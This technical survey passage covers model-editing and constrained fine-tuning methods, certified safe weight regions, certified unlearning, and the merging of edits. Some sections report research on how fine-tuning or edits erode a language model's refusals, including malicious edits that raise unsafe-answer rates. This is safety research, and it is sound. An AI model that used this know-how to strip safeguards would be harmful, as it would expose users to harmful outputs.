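Editors therefore rely on tests. Yang and colleagues measured these rates after a long run of CounterFact edits:

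| Model | Method | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase success (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | AlphaEdit | 99.79 | 90.15 | 73.25 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Fine-tuning | 65.02 | 58.05 | 41.63 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | AlphaEdit | 100.00 | 64.15 | 66.36 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | Fine-tuning | 73.23 | 62.76 | 40.52 |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | AlphaEdit | 99.48 | 75.84 | 72.76 |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | Fine-tuning | 95.17 | 70.87 | 56.12 |

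On Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit's edits all worked on their original prompts but failed on more than a third of the reworded requests. Fine-tuning was 27 points worse on the original prompts but only about one point worse on the reworded ones. AlphaEdit's formula and proof are the same for all three models, so they cannot explain why its success rate on reworded requests is 26 points higher on Llama 3 than on Qwen2.5. The difference presumably comes from how each model represents reworded requests.

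Such figures may overstate how well an edit works for users, because the usual scoring only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. Suppose an edited model gives the new answer, "Paris", a probability of 3%, the old answer, "Seattle", 2%, and the word "the" 40%. The edit counts as a success, although the model's most likely continuation is neither city. A model that had lost all knowledge of the subject and preferred one of the two answers at random would score 50%.

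If the new answer must be the model's top choice, every success also counts on the usual measure, so the usual score is an upper limit for the stricter score on the same prompts. The difference can be very large. On unrelated prompts, the unedited Llama 3 scored 89.5% by the usual measure in the tests by Fang and colleagues, but 21.8% by the stricter one in those by Liu and colleagues. (The two groups may have used different samples of prompts.)

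Results for GPT-2 XL in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) show the drawback of selectivity. The results include GRACE, which stores corrections in a separate dictionary and uses one when an input is close to a stored key. Sutton and colleagues regard GRACE as a variant of their own detector mechanism. The last column comes from MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that combine an edited fact with other facts.

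| Method | Own prompt (%) | Rewordings (%) | Unrelated prompts unchanged (%) | Dependent questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.00 | 3.42 | 100.00 | 25.10 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.25 | 58.34 | 77.56 | 44.08 |
| ROME | 99.35 | 46.71 | 95.91 | 22.90 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.12 | 62.58 | 98.58 | 24.69 |
| GRACE | 99.57 | 3.77 | 98.59 | 24.99 |

GRACE corrected nearly every original prompt, but on rewordings it was hardly better than no edit. AlphaEdit did much better on rewordings and disturbed unrelated prompts as little as GRACE did, so a selective edit doesn't have to do this badly on rewordings. On dependent questions, none of the closed-form edits improved on the unedited model. Only fine-tuning did, and it also disturbed unrelated prompts the most.

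### Edits across languages

Translation is an extreme kind of rewording. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited facts in English and tested them in four other languages. With AlphaEdit on Llama 3.1 8B, efficacy on CounterFact was 97.0% in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu. This is the lenient measure, on which a model equally likely to give either answer would score 50%. ROME scored higher in German (72.6%) than in English (50.8%), so the scores evidently reflect more than how well an edit transfers between languages.

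Verma and colleagues then calculated how much of an English edit reaches the other languages at the edited layer. For ROME, let k₁ be the English key, k₂ the key for the same fact in another language, and C the matrix that summarises the old keys. The edit's effect on k₂ is its effect on k₁ multiplied by

α = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ / k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁.

In the two-coordinate example, the number corresponding to α was 0.6. For German, α peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12, while for Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer. When MEMIT made many edits at once, the signal for the right fact also mixed with the signals for other facts. The combined interference was 8 to 20 times as strong as the right fact's signal in Hindi and Urdu, compared with 4 to 5 times in German.

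A larger α would not be enough, because the other language may need a different output. Let r₁ be the change written for the English prompt, and r₂ the change that a direct edit in the other language would write. The English edit delivers αr₁, so the missing part is r₂ − αr₁. If r₁ = (1, 0), r₂ = (0.5, 0.8) and α = 0.4, the edit delivers (0.4, 0) and leaves (0.1, 0.8) missing. Raising α to 0.5 removes the 0.1, but no value of α can supply the 0.8, because that part is perpendicular to r₁. In the measurements, this perpendicular part was the main obstacle.

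It's less clear how much of the planned output, r₂, the model needs to give the right answer. An editor finds r₂ by gradient search, and other vectors might produce the same answer. In German, nine out of ten edits succeeded although α was at most about 0.4, so an edit can succeed even when the matrix's output falls far short of r₂.

Verma and colleagues trained the model to give translations similar internal vectors. This raised α substantially, but it only partly improved the transfer of edits between languages and somewhat reduced performance on other tasks. They also prove a lower limit on the average error left after correcting the output using only the English change r₁. The limit does not apply to corrections that also use the keys, the prompt or the identity of the language.

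## Can gradient fine-tuning be given the same guarantees?

The theorems about removed directions and preserved keys hold for any weights that meet their conditions, whether a formula or fine-tuning produced them. A developer who imposes those conditions on fine-tuning therefore gets the same guarantees, with the same weaknesses.

### The constraint does the work

Let p = (0.6, 0.8) be a preserved key, and let k = (1, 0) be a new key whose output should change by (1, 3). Suppose that fine-tuning ends with the change

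ΔW = [[1, 2], [3, −1]].

Then ΔWk = (1, 3), as intended, but the output for p also moves, by (2.2, 1). The projector that removes the direction of p is

P = I − ppᵀ = [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]],

and multiplying the trained change by it gives

ΔWP = [[−0.32, 0.24], [2.4, −1.8]].

Applying this to p gives (0, 0). As with AlphaEdit, ΔWPp = 0 for any ΔW, whether it came from a formula, a thousand gradient steps or random numbers. AlphaEdit therefore preserves its keys no more exactly than this projection preserves the output for p.

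Projecting only at the end undoes some of what the model learned, since the output for k changes by (−0.32, 2.4) instead of (1, 3). Projecting at every step works better. Gradient descent from zero then converges to [[1, −0.75], [3, −2.25]], which changes the output for k by exactly (1, 3) and leaves the output for p unchanged. The closed-form solution with the same constraint is the same matrix.

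One has to project the update itself, not just the gradient. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, and its first step keeps little more than their signs. A projected gradient row of (0.64, −0.48) becomes roughly (1, −1), whose dot product with p is −0.2 instead of 0, so the constraint no longer holds.

Fine-tuning usually changes many matrices. As with edits to several layers, the answers to a list of prompts stay the same if every changed matrix gives the same output as before for all the keys it originally received from those prompts, and if biases and normalisation gains stay fixed.

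Ordinary fine-tuning has no such condition. Its loss measures errors only on the new data, so a change that scrambles the output for p doesn't raise the loss unless it also causes errors on that data. There is therefore no reason to expect ΔWp to be zero.

### Fine-tuning inside a protected subspace

Several methods already train under such constraints, mostly because fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won et al., 2026) lists two, SaLoRA and GuardSpace, that project LoRA updates into null spaces computed from the model's activations. LoRA learns a change of the form BA, where A and B are thin matrices. Multiplying by the projection P to get BAP keeps the change at zero on the preserved keys throughout training.

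Kim and colleagues propose a different constraint, WSR-Tune. They run the model on safety examples, which are harmful prompts paired with refusals, and find the main directions uⱼ of the inputs to a weight matrix W. They then rewrite the matrix as WU, where the columns of U are those directions. Entry (i, j) of WU measures how strongly output i responds to direction uⱼ. WSR-Tune freezes the entries to which the loss on the safety examples is most sensitive and trains the rest.

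Kim and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 7 billion weights under four kinds of attack, using a score on which lower is safer. The score was 53.8 after ordinary fine-tuning, 34.0 with 10% of the weights frozen in the original coordinates, and 18.4 with 50% frozen. Freezing 10% in the new coordinates lowered it to 14.7. The choice of coordinates evidently matters, but they measured this safety benefit and did not prove it. Freezing an entry fixes how one output responds to one direction. A real input has components along many directions, so its output can still change through every entry that remains free.

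A more basic doubt is whether safety occupies a subspace that one could protect. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) took the weight difference between a base model and its safety-trained version, and used the strongest directions of that difference as candidate safety subspaces. They then fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems or harmful answers, and projected the resulting updates onto these subspaces.

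The subspaces did not separate the two kinds of update, as they should have if they were specific to safety. Keeping only the part of an update inside a subspace preserved more of both the mathematical improvement and the harmfulness than keeping a random part of the same size. In another experiment, one fifth of the training data was harmful, and Ponkshe and colleagues removed the part of the update inside the subspace. Compared with random projections, this reduced harmfulness about as fast and mathematical accuracy faster. Updates from harmful training and from safety training were never the most similar pair, and were sometimes the least similar.

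This does not affect the identity ΔWPp = 0. Ponkshe and colleagues project on the left, which restricts a matrix's outputs, whereas preserving keys restricts which inputs the change affects. But their result undermines the inference that an update is safe because it is orthogonal to a "safety subspace". They also found that harmful and helpful prompts activate overlapping regions of the model's internal space, so protecting the keys of harmful prompts probably blocks some useful learning.

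Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, also object that training may start out orthogonal to the sensitive directions and still drift into them. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both starting at zero. Safety depends only on y, and the fine-tuning loss is −x − xy. The slope in the y direction is initially zero, so training seems harmless. But as x grows, it creates a slope in y, and after a short training time t, y ≈ t²/2. If the harm is proportional to y², it grows as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result for gradient descent with very small steps, assuming the loss has this sort of curvature.

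Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projections address only the start of training. That goes further than their theorem, which covers unconstrained training whose first gradient happens to avoid the sensitive directions. In the example, projecting every step keeps y at exactly zero. A fixed projector could still fail, though, because the sensitive directions may rotate as the other weights change. We don't know how much this matters in practice, because computing the relevant curvature took too much computation for Springer and colleagues to measure it. They instead measured a simpler quantity, the overlap between the finished update and the sensitive directions, which mostly tracked harmfulness after full fine-tuning but not after LoRA.

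*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also attributes the loss of refusals to curvature changes concentrated in late MLP layers. On this account, the model still internally represents a request as harmful but no longer turns that representation into a refusal. If so, a constraint that preserved only the early representation would not prevent the loss of refusals.

### Regions in which every setting is safe

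Instead of protecting directions, one can look for a whole region of weight settings that all meet a requirement on the model's answers. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a region a locally invariant domain. It must be connected, contain the current weights, and satisfy

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ

for every weight setting θ′ in it. Here φ is a penalty on the model's answer to input x with correct label y, and the average is over the task's data. If φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, δ = 0.1 requires at least 90% accuracy. Any training method may then propose an update, on any data, and the developer moves the result back into the region.

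A region containing only the current weights is valid but permits no updates, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a large region. They mostly use boxes, which give each weight a lower and an upper limit, because projecting onto a box only requires clipping each weight to its limits.

They certify a box with interval bound propagation. Suppose a network outputs w₂·ReLU(w₁x), where w₁ can range from 0.8 to 1.2 and w₂ from 0.9 to 1.1. For x = 1, the hidden value lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the output lies between 0.72 and 1.32. If an output above 0.5 is correct, every setting of the weights in the box gives a correct output for this input. If fine-tuning would set w₁ to 1.5 and w₂ to 0.95, clipping lowers w₁ to 1.2 and leaves w₂ unchanged, so the output is 1.14.

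In a multiclass classifier, an input counts as certified if the lowest possible score of the right class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. For any set of inputs, the certified share is therefore a lower limit on the accuracy of every setting in the box on that set. Finding this limit takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

The search for a large box is itself a gradient method. It maximises

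size of box + λ(δ − average worst-case penalty),

where λ ≥ 0 acts as a price for breaking the requirement. The search alternates between adjusting the limits to raise this quantity and adjusting λ, which should rise while the box breaks the requirement and fall when there is room to spare. Accuracy has no useful slope, so the search uses the probability of the right class instead. It may well stop at a poor box or one that breaks the requirement. That doesn't threaten the guarantee, because a separate calculation certifies the finished box using actual accuracy.

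A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In one run, the box kept growing for 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that best allowed the model to learn the next task appeared early. The later growth was apparently in weights that hardly affect the output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes as the box grows and choose either the one nearest to the proposed update or the one that gives the lowest loss on the new data.

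### How much room the regions leave

In Split-MNIST, a small convolutional network learns ten handwritten digits in five successive pairs. After each pair, the method computes a new box and intersects it with the previous one, so the guarantees for all earlier pairs still hold. Over 100 runs, its average accuracy was competitive with standard methods for reducing forgetting, both when the network had to choose among all digits seen so far and when it only had to tell odd from even. In both settings, accuracy fell as the network learned more pairs. Training on two pairs took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary gradient descent.

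The boxes can be very restrictive. In a two-task test with all digits as possible answers, accuracy on the second task was 20% with a plain box. When the developers had a little data from the second task in advance, they used it to reserve room for the weights that mattered to that task, and accuracy rose to 73%. Without such data, freezing the weights that mattered most to the first task raised second-task accuracy to at most 39%.

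In their larger experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restricted which weights could change. For Split-CIFAR, a similar sequence of tasks with photographs, they trained a ResNet-18 on the first task and then updated only its final classifier. Accuracy was again competitive with the alternatives, and higher when the task was to tell animals from other things, but the guaranteed minimum was lower than the accuracy those alternatives achieved.

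For hate speech, they took fixed text representations from five language models and trained one linear layer on comments from the Jigsaw dataset. They certified a box for that layer and then adapted it to five other datasets. The updates sometimes reduced accuracy slightly on the new dataset, but the certified minimum on Jigsaw was substantial in many cases. A similar experiment extended an English sentiment classifier to other languages, with results comparable to those of a standard method that has no guarantee. Neither experiment changed any weights inside a language model.

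It is no accident that the method does well on a single linear layer. There, the interval bound for each input is exact, because each class has its own weights and all of them can take their worst values at once. (The bound on average accuracy can still be too low, since different inputs may have different worst cases.)

In deeper networks, the bounds become too wide because interval arithmetic ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose a hidden value h lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the next layer copies it twice, and the output is the difference between the copies. The true output is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. This overestimation compounds with depth and width, and uncertainty in early layers passes through more operations than uncertainty in late ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of a sufficiently deep network to end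 up effectively frozen. As they note, the framework applies in principle to models of any size, but for a large language model the certified region may leave almost no room for learning.

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) computes a region of weights instead of confining training to one chosen in advance. The region contains every result the training algorithm could reach if someone replaced up to k training examples. If the loss on a new input varies little across the region, no group of k or fewer training examples can have had much influence on that loss. The method uses this limit on influence to bound how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data.

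### What a test set can guarantee

The certificates above count correct answers on a finite sample, while the definition of a safe region refers to the whole distribution of inputs. Hoeffding's inequality connects the two. If the penalty is always between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − β over the choice of N independent test items, the true average is at most the measured average plus

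√(ln(1/β) / 2N).

For 10,000 items and 99% confidence, the margin is √(4.605/20,000) ≈ 0.015, or about 1.5 percentage points. If a model fails on 2% of the test, its true failure rate is at most about 3.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. For rare failures, a calculation specific to yes-or-no outcomes gives a much tighter bound. A model with no failures in 10,000 items has a true failure rate below 0.05% at the same confidence.

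This guarantee doesn't depend on how the weights were obtained, so it can be given for both edited and fine-tuned models. It also covers the model's actual answers, which the theorems about single layers do not. But it holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test items. A test on ordinary customer questions doesn't bound the failure rate when someone deliberately searches for a wording that fails, and a model with an average failure rate of 3.5% could still fail every time on one particular topic.

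The developer must also choose the model without using these items. A developer who tries 100 edits on the same 10,000 items and picks the best needs a margin of 2.1 points instead of 1.5 to cover all the candidates. Certified regions have the same problem unless the developer fixes the box first and then certifies it on fresh items. The bound then covers every setting in the box at once, including settings that later training selects. The main text of *Provably Safe Model Updates* calls for held-out data, but its pseudocode uses one dataset both to train the model and to compute the box, so a strict certificate would need another sample.

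### Agents with a list of forbidden moves

Sampling is unnecessary if one can list every situation that matters. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The paper uses small grid worlds and assumes a function that marks an action as unsafe if it could lead directly to a forbidden state, such as a hole in a frozen lake. The authors use this function to list every state with at least one unsafe action, and the safe actions available there.

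They then compute a box of network weights in which the agent's preferred action is safe in every listed state. The preferred action can change abruptly, so the search uses the total probability of the safe actions instead. If a state has m safe actions and their total probability exceeds m/(1 + m), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + m) and every unsafe action has a probability below it, so the preferred action is safe. With three safe actions and one unsafe action, a total above 75% is enough. As before, the agent then trains on a new task by ordinary gradient steps, with clipping after each step.

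The table shows averages over ten runs. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a standard method that penalises changes to important weights.

| Environment | Method | Old task: dangerous states handled safely | Old task: episodes without a violation | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
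| Poisoned Apple | Fine-tuning | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | EWC | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, the agent handled 88% of dangerous states safely after ordinary fine-tuning but avoided the holes in only 10% of episodes, because one mishandled state on its usual route is enough to cause a failure. In Poisoned Apple, the mishandled states were evidently not on the agent's usual route. SafeAdapt's guarantee covers both cases because it applies wherever the agent starts.

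The guarantee covers only avoiding holes in the old layout. The agent could still fall into holes in the new layout or fail to reach its old goal, and its average reward on the old Frozen Lake task fell from 1.0 to 0.9. The guarantee also requires an agent that always takes its preferred action, because one that samples actions at random could still choose an unsafe one. Anisimov and colleagues found only a modest loss on the new task when the lake grew to eight by eight squares. But the method needs a complete list of dangerous states, and nobody can list every dangerous conversation with a language model.

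### Removing the influence of training data

One-step formulas have a different kind of guarantee when the aim is to remove a person's data. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require the model after removal to be nearly indistinguishable from one trained without the data. For any set of possible models, the probabilities that removal and retraining produce a model in that set may differ by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε = 0.1.

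Their method takes one Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss to jump to the estimated minimum:

w⁻ = w\* + H⁻¹g.

Here w\* is the trained model, g is the removed example's contribution to the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. Suppose the model is a single number w, fitted to the data 1, 2 and 6 by minimising the sum of (w − x)². The minimum is at the mean, 3. To remove the 6, we compute g = 2(3 − 6) = −6 and H = 2 + 2 = 4, so w⁻ = 3 − 6/4 = 1.5, which is exactly the mean of 1 and 2. The step is exact for every least-squares problem because the second derivatives are the same everywhere.

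For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, the curvature varies, so the step misses slightly. Even a tiny error can reveal the removed data. If a feature occurs in only one person's record, its weight is nonzero only if training used that record, so even a weight of 0.001 reveals that the record was used. Guo and colleagues hide the error by adding a random linear term to the loss during the original training. They bound the error of each removal and retrain from scratch when the total exceeds what the random term can hide. In a test on photographs of scenes, a removal took 0.48 seconds and retraining took 124 seconds. Allowing for over 10,000 removals without retraining lowered the model's accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%.

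In that experiment, a neural network trained on public data extracted the features, and only the linear classifier on top needed the guarantee. The proof requires a convex loss, and more recent work on Newton methods mostly keeps some version of this condition. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) handles cases where the old and new solutions are far apart, but its working example is still a linear model with a convex regulariser. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies long series of deletions under strong convexity.

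The step can be extended to neural networks by adding λI to H, which makes the matrix safely invertible even where the loss is not convex. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) sets out both the original and this damped version. But an invertible matrix does not by itself certify the step. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) write in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* that the proof for the damped version needs a smooth loss, a unique best model and knowledge of the smallest curvature at that model, conditions they consider unrealistic for practical networks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, describes several other ways to extend certified removal to non-convex losses, many of which add noise to gradient training.

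Koloskova and colleagues prove a guarantee for fine-tuning without making any assumption about the loss. They first shrink the weight vector, if necessary, to a length of at most C₀. Two models, one trained with the unwanted data and one without, are then at most 2C₀ apart. Next they fine-tune on the remaining data, limiting each gradient to length C₁ and adding random noise to the weights at every step. With learning rate γ, each step's gradients can push the two models at most 2γC₁ further apart, and enough noise makes the results statistically hard to tell apart. Further fine-tuning on the remaining data then restores accuracy without weakening the guarantee.

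Unlike the guarantees about directions and keys, this one concerns the probabilities with which a procedure produces various models. Nobody can confirm it by inspecting one set of finished weights, so an outsider would also need evidence that the developer ran the procedure. Here the proof does depend on the method, but the method that works for general neural networks is noisy gradient descent, not the one-step formula.

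So far the savings over retraining are modest. On a network with 20,000 weights, Koloskova and colleagues removed a tenth of the training images and reached 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining. When they trained only a three-layer classifier on top of a fixed public network, they reached 60% on a harder set of images after 32 passes instead of 34.

They expect the method to become harder to use as models grow, and a rough calculation shows why. In one of their runs, C₀ was 20 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 per weight. Across 20,000 weights, this noise typically has a length of 0.25 × √20,000 ≈ 35, so each step added a random vector longer than the original model's weight vector. Accuracy fell almost to zero before fine-tuning restored it. In a language model with seven billion weights, the same noise per weight would have a length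 of about 21,000.

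## Do the guarantees survive when edits are combined?

Developers correct a model's facts month after month, compress it to make it cheaper to run, and may merge changes from several teams. In some of these cases the proof for each edit carries over to the result, but in others the combined weights lack a property that every edit had on its own.

### Adding edits that preserve the same keys

Suppose that each of the changes Δ₁, …, Δₙ leaves the outputs for the preserved keys K₀ exactly as they were, so that every ΔᵢK₀ = 0. Then

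(W + Δ₁ + … + Δₙ)K₀ = WK₀,

for any number of edits in any order, as Liu and colleagues note in *BetaEdit*. All the edits must preserve the same keys, however. If one team preserves only p and another only q, the sum of their edits may change the outputs for both.

The equation also does not protect facts that earlier edits wrote. Take a matrix with one output and a preserved key p = (1, 0, 0). A first edit, (0, 1, 0), raises the output for the key k = (0, 1, 0) by 1. A second edit should raise the output for (0, 1, 1) by 2. The smallest change that leaves p alone is (0, 1, 1), but it raises the output for k by another 1, doubling the first edit's intended effect. If the editor adds k to the preserved list, the second edit becomes (0, 0, 2) and disturbs neither p nor k. *ManiEdit* includes earlier edits in its constraint in this way, which substantially reduced the disturbance to their keys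 over 500 successive edits. But exact protection uses up one free direction per fact, so a null space with 1,000 dimensions can protect at most 1,000 facts.

Projecting each weight change only against earlier ones makes the result depend on their order. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) examines this for the weight changes of several fine-tuned models. The first change is left intact, while the last loses everything it shares with the others. Projecting each change against all the others makes the order irrelevant, but the projected changes are still not orthogonal to one another.

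### Removing several directions

Removal edits multiply the matrix instead of adding to it, and their guarantees do not combine so easily. Let W be the identity matrix. Removing r = (1, 0) gives [[0, 0], [0, 1]], and then removing s = (0.6, 0.8) gives

[[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]] · [[0, 0], [0, 1]] = [[0, −0.48], [0, 0.36]].

For the input (0, 1), the output is (−0.48, 0.36). It has no component along s, but its component along r is −0.48, although the first edit had brought this to zero. This happens because the second edit subtracted a multiple of s, which has a component of 0.6 along r. In this example, the second edit therefore destroyed the property that the removal theorem had guaranteed after the first.

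The order matters too. Removing s first and r second gives [[0, 0], [−0.48, 0.36]], which writes along s but not along r. Repeating both removals shrinks what is left by a factor of 0.6² = 0.36 per round, so it never reaches zero. The problem disappears only if r and s are orthogonal.

The developer can avoid it by removing the whole subspace that r and s span. Subtracting the component of s that lies along r leaves (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1). The edit then projects out (1, 0) and (0, 1) together. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) uses this procedure to erase several concepts from an image generator.

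In the two-dimensional example, nothing is left of W. A model with 4,096 coordinates would still have 4,094 dimensions, but it may lose directions that should have been kept. Suppose r = (1, 0, 0) and s = (0.99, 0.14, 0) are two estimates of the same toxic direction. Their span contains (0, 1, 0), which resembles neither of them and may reflect only sampling noise. Removing s alone would reduce what the matrix writes along (0, 1, 0) by about 2%, whereas removing the span would delete it entirely.

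*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) makes the related objection that a projector built only from the concepts to erase can also remove what they share with content worth keeping. Its method first subtracts the shared part from the directions to be erased. The kept content then stays exactly the same, but the erasure is incomplete. For example, to keep (1, 0) and erase (0.6, 0.8), the method removes only the direction (0, 1). This turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0.6, 0), which still has 60% of the original length.

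### Thousands of edits in a row

AlphaEdit's null space is only approximate, and leakage grows as edits accumulate. Suresh and Hariharan used the official code to test how long the protection lasts.

They closely reproduced the original results at 2,000 edits. On Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, efficacy on CounterFact was 99.3% (originally 98.9%) and specificity was 69.0% (originally 67.9%). They then continued to 10,000 edits and concluded that performance is stable up to about 3,000 edits and degrades after about 5,000. The table shows F1 scores for Llama 3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

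| Test | No edits | 3,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| SST (sentiment) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| XSTest (refusals) | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

XSTest mixes dangerous requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Llama 3's score of 0.33 from 6,000 edits onwards is probably what a model gets for treating every request alike. (On a balanced test, a constant answer has an F1 of 0.67 for one class and 0 for the other, which average 0.33.) If so, the model no longer distinguishes the two kinds of request, but we can't tell from the score whether it answers everything or refuses everything. The other three models scored only about 0.4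 before any edits, so their scores had little room to fall.

The figure of 3,000 edits does not hold for every model. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights fell from 0.54 to 0.16 on MMLU after 1,000 edits. Its efficacy was still 97.5% after 2,000 edits, so a model can do very well on an editing benchmark after losing most of its general ability.

I would put less weight on the CounterFact scores from the longer runs.

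At 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 49% on all four models, about chance, but at 10,000 it returned to 97.8% on GPT-J and 69.4% on Llama 3. Another 5,000 edits are unlikely to have repaired GPT-J, and in the runs by Liu and colleagues, AlphaEdit still worked well on GPT-J after 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact. They also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text, and replacing a generation function that had caused similar trouble in the unedited models did not fix this.

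Results vary widely across newer model families. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, efficacy was 99.8% on Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights and over 90% on two Llama 3.2 models, but 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma 2. The Phi-3 result is hard to interpret because even the unedited model gave "Paris" and "Berlin" almost the same tiny probability of being the capital of France.

Gemma 2 normalises the MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. The null-space guarantee still holds for an exactly preserved key, although Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the normalisation undermines it. If Δk = 0, the normalisation receives the same vector as before and returns the same result. It can distort the new value, which may well be why the edits failed, but AlphaEdit's theorem does not guarantee that edits will store new facts.

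None of these runs contradicts AlphaEdit's theorem, which covers neither exam scores nor refusals.

### Refusals after harmless edits

AlphaEdit samples its preserved keys from ordinary facts, so its proof does not cover a model's refusals. In *SAME*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless edits damage these refusals. They made CounterFact edits to the chat versions of two models and counted how often the models gave unsafe answers to malicious questions.

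| Unsafe answers (%) | No edits | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B), AlphaEdit | 12.3 | 12.3 | 14.0 | 21.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3 (8B), MEMIT | 12.3 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 13.3 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3 (8B), SAME | 12.3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 (4B), AlphaEdit | 9.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 14.0 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 (4B), MEMIT | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3 (4B), SAME | 9.7 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 7.9 |

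The rate clearly rose with AlphaEdit. With MEMIT, it barely changed on Qwen3 and rose by less than three points on Llama 3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rate later fell on Llama 3 with AlphaEdit because the model's general ability had declined, and a damaged model may be worse at giving harmful help. They report that Qwen3 collapsed after 3,500 edits with AlphaEdit.

SAME, their own method, changes AlphaEdit in two ways. It expands the preserved sample to include keys from malicious questions that the model refuses, and it pushes both the target vector and the weight update along a "safety direction". They estimate this direction by comparing the model's internal vectors when it is told to answer anything with those when it is told to refuse harmful questions.

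In a harder test, a fifth of the 1,000 edits were malicious, such as teaching the model to answer "Yes" when asked whether it is a racist. On Qwen3, the rate of unsafe answers was 53.6% with AlphaEdit, 13.3% with SAME's larger preserved sample alone, and 10.6% when SAME's safety direction was added. On Llama 3, the rates were 54.1%, 42.0% and 31.7%. Most of the benefit on Qwen3 therefore seems to come from the larger preserved sample, though AlphaEdit had also damaged that model's general ability. SAME's null space is also approximate, so the method reduced unsafe answers in these tests but doesn't guarantee refusals.

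### Merging edits from several parties

Hospitals or banks may want to correct a shared model without showing one another their edits. Each can compute an update privately and send it to a server, which merges the updates. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) shows that a standard way of merging breaks AlphaEdit's guarantee even when the null space is exact.

If the server multiplies each update by an ordinary number and adds the results, every preserved key stays preserved. But an existing method called CollabEdit uses matrices as weights:

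Δ = Δ₁M₁ + … + ΔₙMₙ, with Mᵢ = Cᵢ(C₁ + … + Cₙ)⁻¹,

where Cᵢ = KᵢKᵢᵀ summarises party i's new keys. The merged update acts on a preserved key p by first turning it into Mᵢp. Party i's update ignores p, but it need not ignore Mᵢp.

For example, let p = (1, 0), and let the matrix have one output. The first party wants to raise the output for (1, 1) by 1 and computes the update (0, 1). The second wants to raise the output for (0, 1) by 3 and computes (0, 3). Both leave p alone. The weights are M₁ = [[1, 0], [1, 0]] and M₂ = [[0, 0], [−1, 1]], and the merged update is

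(0, 1)M₁ + (0, 3)M₂ = (1, 0) + (−3, 3) = (−2, 3).

This gives both parties exactly the change they asked for, but it lowers the output for p by 2.

CollabEdit's weights work for MEMIT because each party's weight cancels the inverse matrix in its own update, so the server can apply a single inverse for all the edits. They don't cancel the different inverse in AlphaEdit's formula. In FedAlphaEdit, each party also sends a projected summary of its keys, PAᵢP, where Aᵢ covers its new and earlier edits. The server uses these summaries to build weights that cancel AlphaEdit's inverse. Sugawara and Okada prove that the result equals what AlphaEdit would produce if one party made all the edits.

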